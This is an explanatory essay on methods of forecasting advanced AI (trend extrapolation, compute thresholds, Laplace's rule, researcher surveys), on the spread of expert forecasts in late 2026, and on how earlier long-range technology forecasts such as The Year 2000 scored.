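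Forecasters often predict AI progress by extending the trend in a measure of ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before an AI fails at it too often. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, long used the trend in these estimates to predict the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop coding with AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) describes two large weaknesses of that approach. Nobody knows what length of task an automated coder would have to manage, or even whether any finite length would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether the trend will bend upward, and the predicted date depends heavily on the answer. The group now prefers to extend estimates of how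 much AI speeds up engineers, a measure that at least has a more natural endpoint.

### Setting a resource threshold

Another way to forecast when a technology will arrive is to estimate how much of some resource it needs, then work out when people will have that much. For machine intelligence, forecasters have usually chosen computing power as the resource and used the brain's computing power as the target.

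In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the work of a human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and he expected affordable machines of that power in the 2020s. That same year, Bostrom took 10¹⁴ as a lower bound and got an upper bound of 10¹⁷ by counting neurons, connections and signals. He thought that if Moore's law held, computers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

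The hardware forecast was very accurate. The fastest supercomputer passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, and another had passed 10¹⁷ by 2018. Neither could think like a person, because nobody knew how to program or train a computer to do so. A threshold like this can at best show when one obstacle will be gone.

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which she wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020, dealt with part of this problem by estimating the computing needed to *train* an AI, rather than to run it. The calculation is short:

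years to wait = log(computing needed ÷ computing available now) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

The growth factor combines spending, cheaper chips and algorithmic progress (methods that get the same result from less computing). No one could observe the computing needed, so Cotra made several guesses based on biology, such as the computing power of a human brain, and took a weighted average. Her central estimate was in the 2050s.

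Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed Cotra's report in early 2026 and found most of its premises impressively right. AI did improve mainly through more computing, and Cotra came close on both spending and the price of chips. Her large mistake was assuming that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the figure turned out to be about 200 percent.

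A hypothetical target shows how much the rate of algorithmic progress matters. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Suppose the target is 10³⁵, a trillion times more, and the physical computing used for training grows 3.6-fold a year, the later estimate that Astral Codex Ten quotes. If algorithms improve by 30 percent a year, the combined growth factor is about 4.7 and the wait is 18 years. If they improve by 200 percent a year, the factor is 10.8 and the wait is less than 12 years. A realistic model also has to assume that spending growth eventually slows, since no company can multiply its budget forever, and this makes the estimated date later.

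Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study which found that the computing needed to match the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68 percent a year. She chose a slower rate because she thought researchers make faster progress on narrow, well-defined tests than they would on a transformative system. Later research suggested the opposite, that progress is slow on easy problems, where people have already found the best tricks, and much faster on hard ones.

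*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives similar growth rates of about 4.5-fold a year for training computation since 2010 and 3-fold for algorithms. When growth is this fast, an error in the target shifts the forecast date less. If effective computing grows more than tenfold a year, a target that is a thousand times too low makes the forecast only about three years too early. At the pace of Moore's law in 1998, with a doubling every 18 months, the same error would have made it 15 years too early. Fast growth also makes the date depend on how long that growth can last, which is determined by money, chips and electricity rather than by facts about the brain.

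### Counting the years without success

A forecaster who distrusts both trends and targets can ask how long people have been trying. The standard tool is a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. Suppose that every year has the same unknown chance of success, and that at the start every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the chance of *n* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 1). After *n* failures, the chance of *k* more is therefore (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1), which leaves

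chance of success in the next *k* years = *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1)

AI became a field of research at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Seventy years later, nobody has built a machine that matches people at everything. If each year counts as one trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 10/81 chance, or about 12 percent, that someone will build one in the next ten years.

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of 1956 as the year serious attempts began. It would be 40 percent if they began with AlexNet in 2012, and 2.5 percent if they began with Blaise Pascal's mechanical calculator in 1642.

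After so many years, the unit of time matters much less than it would have in 1956. Counting in decades now gives 1/9, or 11 percent, and counting in months gives 12.5 percent. In 1956 there were no failures on record, and Laplace's rule gives a first attempt a 50 percent chance of success whether an attempt lasts a decade, a year or a month. The chance of success in the first decade would therefore have been 50 percent counting in decades, 91 percent counting in years and 99 percent counting in months.

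Counting effort instead of time changes the estimate again. If researchers do as much work in the next ten years as they did in the field's seventy-year history, the chance that the technology arrives in that decade rises to about 50 percent.

Tom Davidson tried to repair the rule in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on what he called semi-informative priors. The forecaster chooses a chance of success for the first attempt, 1/*N*, instead of accepting one half. The formula becomes *k*/(*N* + *n* + *k* − 1), and Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson looked at how often ambitious research efforts have succeeded and settled on an *N* of around 300 for yearly attempts, with a range from 100 to 1,000. For the next ten years the two rules compare as follows:

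| Start of the count | Years without success | Laplace's rule | Davidson's formula, *N* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 14 | 40% | 3.1% |
| 1956 (Dartmouth workshop) | 70 | 12% | 2.6% |
| 1642 (Pascal's calculator) | 384 | 2.5% | 1.4% |

The start date now matters far less, but the answer depends on *N*. Counting from 1956, an *N* of 100 gives 5.6 percent and an *N* of 1,000 gives 0.9 percent. Davidson also counted attempts by research effort and by computing power, both of which have grown quickly. This raised his overall estimate to about 8 percent by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 percent.

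These figures leave out nearly everything known about AI. The count goes up by one each year, however much progress researchers made. Davidson meant his estimate as a starting point for people to use before looking at the evidence, and it is most useful as a check on someone who gives a very high or very low probability but can't explain why.

### Asking researchers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led the best-known series of surveys of AI researchers. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), her team contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 responded. The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving within 45 years, or by about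 2061.

The team also asked about full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and this date should be no later than the one for HLMI. Yet the forecast date was 77 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the gap in the larger 2023 survey at more than 69 years. A change of wording that should hardly matter moved the answer by decades, perhaps because people picture a list of skills when they read "task" and a surgeon or a judge when they read "occupation".

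Smaller choices in how a survey is worded and analysed also affect the forecast. AI Impacts asks some people for the probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by given years and others for the year by which it reaches a given probability, then fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. People asked about given years tend to give answers that imply later arrival. Using the mean to combine the curves is also debatable. If three researchers put the chance by some year at 90, 20 and 10 percent, the mean is 40 percent and the median is 20. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* rates switching to the median as having a high impact on the result, with very low confidence that it would be an improvement.

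The survey answers hardly changed for years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports another team's survey from late 2019, gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The same team also re-surveyed a small panel of people from the earlier survey. Their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the panel was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Grace's 2022 survey again gave 2060 for HLMI.

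Then, in 2023, the date moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier over the same year. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The 2023 survey also drew on twice as many conferences, so part of the change may come from a different mix of people. Still, the combined forecast had barely changed during the previous six years of AI progress, and such a sudden shift fits Karnofsky's worry that people answer these questions without much thought.

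Survey results also depend on who responds. People who believe in a field's potential may be more likely to join it and to answer surveys about it. The forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were a self-selected group that included many junior AI professionals. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90 percent expected it by 2040.

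Newer surveys ask about narrower events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 expert panel, one quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it 30 percent. Inc. Russia reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, in November 2026.

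In the panel's later round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2030. Superforecasters, who have a proven record on short-range questions, said 2028, and the public said 2037. These questions are less open to interpretation than HLMI, but relating success on eight-hour software tasks to a transformed economy still takes judgment.

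### The spread of AI forecasts in late 2026

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave one of the earliest dates for advanced AI. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, co-founders of what is now Google DeepMind, both moved their dates closer that autumn, according to Inc. Russia and Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at the same company, expects a longer wait, which he discussed with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord for Forethought, gives a wider forecast.

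| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI": an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do | 65% before 2028 |
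| Demis Hassabis | AGI with all human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists and artists | 2028 or 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion that makes AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the pace of science and technology | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |

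Legg appears more optimistic than Hassabis mostly because the two define AGI differently. Legg defines "minimal AGI" by what an ordinary person can do. His "full AGI", which includes new scientific theories and symphonies, is much closer to what Hassabis means. Hassabis's test is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which puts it in the early 2030s. On the stricter definition, Legg may therefore be the more cautious of the two.

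A superhuman AI researcher could exist for years before it changed most people's work. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50 percent chance that by 2034 AI *could* do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, but only even odds that it would actually do half of them less than ten years later. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that he had earlier estimated about 2055 to 2060 for US economic growth above 5 percent a year. Some of the difference may be a change of mind, but economic growth is also a different event, which depends on customers, factories and laws.

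The forecasts also differ in their conditions and form. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a treaty that delayed everything until 2035 wouldn't prove its forecast wrong. Some forecasters give the probability of arrival before a fixed year and others give a median, but neither figure shows much about how likely the years on either side are. Ord illustrates this with an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo for AI at least as good as top experts. Its most likely year was 2028 and its median was 2030, but its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

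These differences between forecasts matter less than they seem to for the argument about working on distant technologies. A median of 2038 means a better than even chance of arrival within 20 years, so certainty of arrival by then would less than double that chance. The differences matter far more for how much time is left for early work to have an effect, and Ord wants plans that allow for both early and late arrival.

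### What moved the dates, and what the slower side replies

The main evidence behind the AI Futures Project's update was a report by METR. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of that much acceleration by November.

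They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive. A straight-line extension of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing worthwhile experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up that staff report in their own work gave mid-2028, and extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated gave late 2027. The group also took its full model, kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure, and got a median of February 2027. Adding a lower estimate of the acceleration in May made the date later again.

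The methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, but they are not independent. Most of them rely on recent figures from a single company, and several extend about a year of data by another year. In Farmer and Lafond's terms, *m* is very small, which makes the trend unreliable. The filtered model is also weak because it keeps only the rare runs of a model that had just failed a test. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but could not reach a strong conclusion.

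The group's dates have moved both earlier and later. Ord notes that Kokotajlo's median was once 2027 and then moved somewhat later. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI Futures Project then moved Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by November the group again expected a superhuman researcher in 2027. The milestones differ, but swings of several years suggest that the true uncertainty is at least that large.

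Hassabis shortened his timeline even faster. In January 2026 he still put AGI five to ten years away, and by October he said two to three. According to Tom's Guide, part of his confidence comes from the progress of AI agents, which can use tools and carry out long tasks. He also said he uses some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the subject seriously, so his interviews may not all be measured forecasts. Legg raised his estimate from 50 to 65 percent during a run of mathematical results that included the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

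In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, sided with Hassabis's January position and argued that AGI won't arrive this decade. Like Hassabis, he reasoned that AI systems could solve problems that people set but could not invent a new theory or a new kind of art. AI has since solved far harder problems, which weakens the argument, though proving someone else's conjecture still isn't the kind of invention Hassabis asked for.

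Erdil accepts that AI is improving quickly but disagrees with Kokotajlo about the "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research so much that progress accelerates sharply even with a fixed stock of computer chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10 to 20 percent chance of such a loop over the next three years. If research depends on experiments that need chips, even a million excellent AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for computing power. Kokotajlo replies that AI is close to automating the whole research process, probably in 2027, and that today's limitations, such as how much data AI needs to learn something, will then shrink quickly. Neither view has been tested directly, because nobody has yet run an AI company without human researchers.

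The blogger thezvi takes a position between the two in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreeing that dates should move closer but putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. In thezvi's view, much of the November rush was people catching up with what the companies had been reporting for months. A forecaster who had already counted that evidence shouldn't count it again when METR confirms it.

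The most concrete reply from those who expect slower progress is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in which Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. Naam compares the forecasts with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

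This is good evidence against reading a benchmark trend as a measure of useful work, but it doesn't directly contradict the November update. METR's estimate of faster progress concerned Anthropic, and Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company hadn't released figures of the same detail and quality. Performance on messy tasks could also be improving slowly at one company while research speeds up at another. Comparable task data from Anthropic would show whether its faster progress extends to ordinary work.

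## How earlier long-range technology forecasts turned out

Organised attempts to forecast technology go back at least to the 1930s, and most of the dates they predicted for have now passed. Researchers who checked the forecasts report hit rates from 3 percent to more than 75 percent. Both the quality of the forecasts and the rules for counting a hit varied, so the rates mean little without knowing how the forecasts were made and scored.

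### Four large exercises

In 1937 a US government committee led by the sociologist William Ogburn published *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a survey of how new inventions might affect American life. Inventions usually take decades to spread, so Ogburn looked mostly at ones that already existed but that few people used, such as television, synthetic rubber, plastics and the mechanical cotton picker. These were good choices, and the committee was right to worry that the cotton picker would push farm workers out of the South. But this approach could easily miss inventions that were still secret or in a laboratory. The committee's list of important inventions left out nuclear power, antibiotics, radar and the jet engine, all of which were in use within 20 years.

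Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer looked further ahead in their 1964 *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They wrote it for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had begun as an arm of the US Air Force, and covered science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. The study made the Delphi method famous. RAND had developed this method in the 1950s to get a single forecast from many experts without putting them in a room together. It works like this:

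1. The organisers recruit a panel of experts, who reply by questionnaire and don't know who gave which answer.
2. Each expert lists developments that seem both important and possible within the period.
3. The organisers merge the lists and send them back, and each expert says when each development will probably happen.
4. The organisers work out the median date and the range that holds the middle half of the answers. They ask anyone outside that range to change the answer or give a reason for it.
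5. Everyone sees the new figures and the reasons, then answers again. The process stops when the answers settle, and the last median is the forecast.

Suppose nine experts predict an invention for 1975, 1978, 1980, 1982, 1985, 1990, 1995, 2005 and 2030. The median is 1985 and the middle half runs from 1980 to 1995, so the organisers ask the two earliest and the two latest forecasters for their reasons. Panellists answer anonymously, which keeps a famous or forceful member from swaying the rest. The answers usually move closer together between rounds. This can happen because people learned something or because they don't like being the odd one out. Panellists can also agree on a date while having different ideas of what the event is.

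The best-known forecast of the period was *The Year 2000* (1967) by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Kahn and Wiener assembled it from five years of work at the Hudson Institute, which Kahn had co-founded. A commission of thirty people had wanted a list of likely developments as a starting point for discussing policy. Most of the book consists of scenarios that Kahn and Wiener did not offer as predictions. They pointed out that a "surprise-free" projection could be the most likely of a thousand futures and still have less than a 1 percent chance of happening. But they also listed 100 technical innovations that they called very likely by 2000, and most attempts to score the book's forecasts have focused on that list.

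Japan's government has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since its Science and Technology Agency finished the first in 1971. For that survey, the agency asked a few thousand specialists about hundreds of possible developments over the next 30 years. Repeating the exercise has allowed officials to check the old lists. By their count, under a third of the first survey's topics had fully come true after about 20 years, and around two-thirds had come true at least partly.

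### Checking the forecasts

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Expertise in the particular field made no difference to accuracy, and general technical expertise made little. Predictions that nothing would change were about as accurate as predictions of change. Forecasters were significantly worse at predicting a technology's effects than the technology itself, which weakens any case for early work that depends on predicting both.

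In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to rate Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations. A rating of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, 3 meant "not yet", and 5 meant a prediction that made the panellist wonder what the forecasters were thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. This is fairly strict, since a forecast that six panellists rated 2 and two rated 3 would fail. About 45 percent passed. The best-rated forecasts included business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and cheap worldwide communication. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

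Accuracy varied widely between fields. Albright sorted the innovations into nine fields, including defence, materials, health and aerospace. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, while the share was below about 50 percent in every other field. According to Albright, forecasters did better in computers and communication because the equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, which gave them a trend to follow.

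Kahn and Wiener look much worse if one also counts their confidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. If that means a 90 percent chance for each item, their Brier score is about 0.45, against 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time. Muehlhauser considered a more generous reading, in which they meant only that most items had a "great likelihood" of between 65 and 90 percent. Even at 65 percent, the score is 0.29. Muehlhauser preferred the harsher reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds of up to 5 to 1 in favour, or 83 percent, so the first hundred must have seemed more likely than that.

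The most favourable result comes from Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*. They judged the accuracy of several authors' 1990s forecasts about military technology in 2020 to be "respectably high". Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, gives the overall rate as 76 percent. Kott and Perconti had to judge the forecasts about two years before 2020. Military equipment also takes a long time to develop and stays in service for decades, so a well-informed writer in 1995 could already see part of what armies would be using in 2020.

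### Which methods did better

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested nine features of each forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best at predicting when. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), a 2012 extension of the project used 2,016 documents just to establish whether predicted events had occurred.

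Muehlhauser then commissioned a study of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), the resulting study, covered 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including Gordon and Helmer's study and *The Year 2000*. Only eight were too vague to assess under the study's rules, but the researchers could establish what had happened for just 435. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length from the predicted date, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster had given a range of years, the event had to fall inside it.

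By this rule 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35 percent. *The Year 2000* got 12 right out of 32, and Gordon and Helmer got 11 out of 61. After removing 12 forecasts with extreme errors, Mullins compared the methods, and the five with reasonably large samples came out as follows:

| Method | Forecasts | Happened on time | Happened at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending trends with numbers | 78 | 49% | 67% |
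| Judging trends without numbers | 36 | 42% | 69% |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% |

A random guess would have succeeded 21 percent of the time. Four of the five methods in Mullins's table scored too far above that for chance to be a likely explanation. Mullins reports that every method beat guessing, but the statistical test could only have shown that a method did worse than guessing. Expert opinion passed the test because its score of 17 percent was close enough to 21 for the gap to be luck.

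The poor result for experts also contradicts the earlier finding that they are best at predicting *whether* something will happen. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer, and all the forecasts that judged trends without numbers came from a single NASA report. The table may therefore reflect differences between a few documents and their subjects more than differences between methods. Gordon and Helmer's RAND panels forecast things like weapons and automation, while many of the trend forecasts were about the growth of cities.

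Accuracy barely changed with the length of the forecast. The success rate was 34 percent for ten-year forecasts, 33 percent for those of 11 to 20 years and 37 percent for longer ones. However, the scoring rule allows a 30-year forecast to be off by nine years and a ten-year forecast by only three, so the result suggests at most that errors grow no faster than the length of the forecast.

Both projects also found that events were about as likely to come before the predicted date as after it. This may still be consistent with Muehlhauser's impression that futurists usually predict events too early, because the error in years can only be measured for events that have happened. In the 2018 study, only 236 of the 423 events had happened, and leaving out the other 187 removes many of the forecasts most likely to have been too optimistic.

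### Science-fiction writers and futurists

Karnofsky wanted to test people who had thought about future technology but weren't famous for being right about it, so he asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of their nonfiction, and ignored their fiction. It pulled out every prediction it could find related to technology, then put each in one of three categories: right, wrong, and ambiguous or a near miss. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions.

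These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. The last three columns show how much depends on the unclear cases:

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Hit rate without unclear cases | If unclear counts as wrong | If unclear counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |
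| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% | 37% | 52% |

Arb also rated how far each prediction went beyond what people already expected. Of the predictions that went furthest, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong, and Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky concluded that Asimov was impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein bad, and that as a group they did about as well as one would expect from thoughtful people making a casual attempt.

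That seems a fair reading of the numbers, but the choice of writers may have improved them. A commenter on Karnofsky's post suggested that science fiction is more likely to become a classic if its picture of the future holds up, so the "Big Three" may owe part of their status to good guesses. Another pointed out that Asimov was already a well-known futurologist.

Dan Luu, a programmer and blogger, came to nearly the opposite conclusion after reviewing futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones. Several had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Of the rest, Luu rated the physicist Michio Kaku's accuracy at 3 percent, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's at 7 percent and the business speaker Patrick Dixon's at 10 percent. The futurists tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew little about, and they rarely examined their past mistakes.

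In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to the human life span every year, and that within ten years it would be adding more than a year. At that point a person's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking. But according to Luu, life expectancy was rising by only about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poor countries catching up, which has little bearing on how long the longest-lived people can live.

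To find methods that worked, Luu had to add people remembered for good predictions, such as the early leaders of Microsoft. They knew their subject deeply and had plenty of inside information. Luu acknowledges that this is weak evidence about what makes forecasters accurate, since these people were chosen for having been right. One addition, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100 percent, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions.

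Kurzweil and his admirers have claimed 86 percent accuracy, based on counting 127 of 147 predictions as correct or essentially correct. Karnofsky cites two outside assessments of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. Of the predictions for 2009, about as many were at least weakly true as false. Of those for 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones almost 3 to 1. These assessments cover different lists, but Luu's 7 percent is for the Wikipedia list that an article had cited to support the 86 percent claim. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to Luu's criticism of Karnofsky, attributes some of the disagreement to different ways of judging a track record.

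### Predictions of AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), a frequently cited study of AI forecasts, turned out to contain a mistake. The study used a database of 257 predictions made since the 1950s and assigned a single median date to each of the 95 that gave some idea of when AI would arrive. It concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. Armstrong and Sotala repeated this conclusion in a 2015 chapter and reported that the most common prediction put AI 15 to 25 years away.

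Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced Armstrong and Sotala's finding about experts to an error in how they built and interpreted a spreadsheet, and both agreed. People can therefore no longer cite the study as proof that AI researchers know no more about timing than anyone else. The researchers' predictions still differed from one another by decades, so most of them had to be far off.

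### One forecast with two scores

Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether the forecast was right depends on what "wide access" means. If it means that specialists across a country can search the store from where they work, the forecast was right, because the US National Library of Medicine began offering its medical index to distant libraries over telephone lines in 1971. If it has to include ordinary households, the forecast was wrong by ten years, because most American homes did not have internet access until about 2001. Had the study's panel given the forecast an 80 percent chance, its Brier score would be 0.04 under the first reading and 0.64 under the second, and two scorers could disagree this much without either making a factual mistake.

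Precise numbers don't always make a forecast clear. In 1977 forecasters predicted that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, and Muehlhauser lists this among the forecasts clear enough to judge. New cars sold in 2000 averaged about 28, but all the cars on the road averaged about 22, so whether the forecast was right depends on which cars it meant.

The same thing happened with Heinlein. In 1949 he forecast that a continent-wide radar net with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and Arb first marked this as correct. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, a reader objected that no central computer flies the planes. Arb's data collector agreed that the mark was an error and proposed "ambiguous", but the reader still thought the forecast was a complete miss. They also disagreed about Heinlein's statement that space travel would come much sooner than in fifty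 years. The reader wanted to mark it correct because Sputnik flew eight years later. The collector replied that the passage is about an old woman retiring to the Moon, so Heinlein must have meant travel for ordinary people. The reader then found the book and accepted that the context pointed that way.

Scorers can still disagree when one of them is a machine. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used OpenAI models to extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. Ten of these predictions matched ones on Arb's list, and seven of the ten got the same score that Arb had given them.

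### Why Muehlhauser learned so little

In 2019 Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence to find out how far a grantmaker like Open Philanthropy could rely on long-range forecasts. He decided that past exercises taught him little, for seven reasons:

1. Many forecasts are too vague. Gordon and Helmer expected "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, which could mean one universal vaccine or the wide use of several ordinary ones.
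2. Some precise forecasts are hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources that researchers found disagreed, and one of them started at age 15.
3. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration.
4. There is usually no baseline. Hardly anyone put the same questions to ordinary educated people at the time, or compared the forecasts with a simple extension of the trend.
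5. Forecasters had little reason to be accurate. Muehlhauser found no sign that the organisers or funders of even the most famous exercises ever checked the results.
6. The studies can't show what caused better accuracy, because nobody assigned forecasters to different methods at random.
7. Old forecasts may be a poor guide to new ones, which ask other questions and come from people with different training. Philip Tetlock's studies avoid most of the other problems, but mainly cover politics and economics over shorter periods.

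The most serious problem is the lack of a baseline. Without one, nobody can say whether 45 percent is a good score for *The Year 2000*. The score would be impressive if informed people in 1967 had expected 10 of the innovations, but poor if they had expected 60. Arb tried to address this with difficulty ratings, but the raters already knew the outcomes, and a forecast that came true can look obvious afterwards. Muehlhauser was also unconvinced by the random guess that Mullins used for comparison.

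The missing probabilities are less of a problem for the case for early attention, because an overconfident forecaster can still be worth hearing. Karnofsky makes this point about Kahn and Wiener, whose hit rate is much easier to defend than their stated confidence of 90 to 95 percent.

### Patterns across the studies

Forecasts about computing have done better than most. Albright found this for the 1967 forecasts, and Fye and colleagues found it for computers and robots in a different collection, though they couldn't explain it from their data. Kott and Perconti also found that forecasts about gathering and processing information did better than forecasts about physical effects such as the force of a weapon. This is encouraging for AI forecasts that extend a trend in chips or computing power, but less so for forecasts of what machines will be able to do with that power. Gordon and Helmer's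 study also forecast "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and for decades predictions that human-level AI would arrive by a particular date failed while computers improved roughly on schedule.

The effects of a technology are harder to predict than the technology itself. Wise found this for 1890 to 1940, and *Futurism's Track Record* reports the same impression. Arb's figures also support it. Excluding unclear cases, the three writers were right on 110 of 216 predictions (51 percent) about what technology would be able to do, and on 61 of 173 (35 percent) about how it would interact with the economy or culture. In the 2018 study, economic forecasts were the least accurate of the six fields, with 17 successes out of 91, but few of these forecasts were about the effects of an invention.

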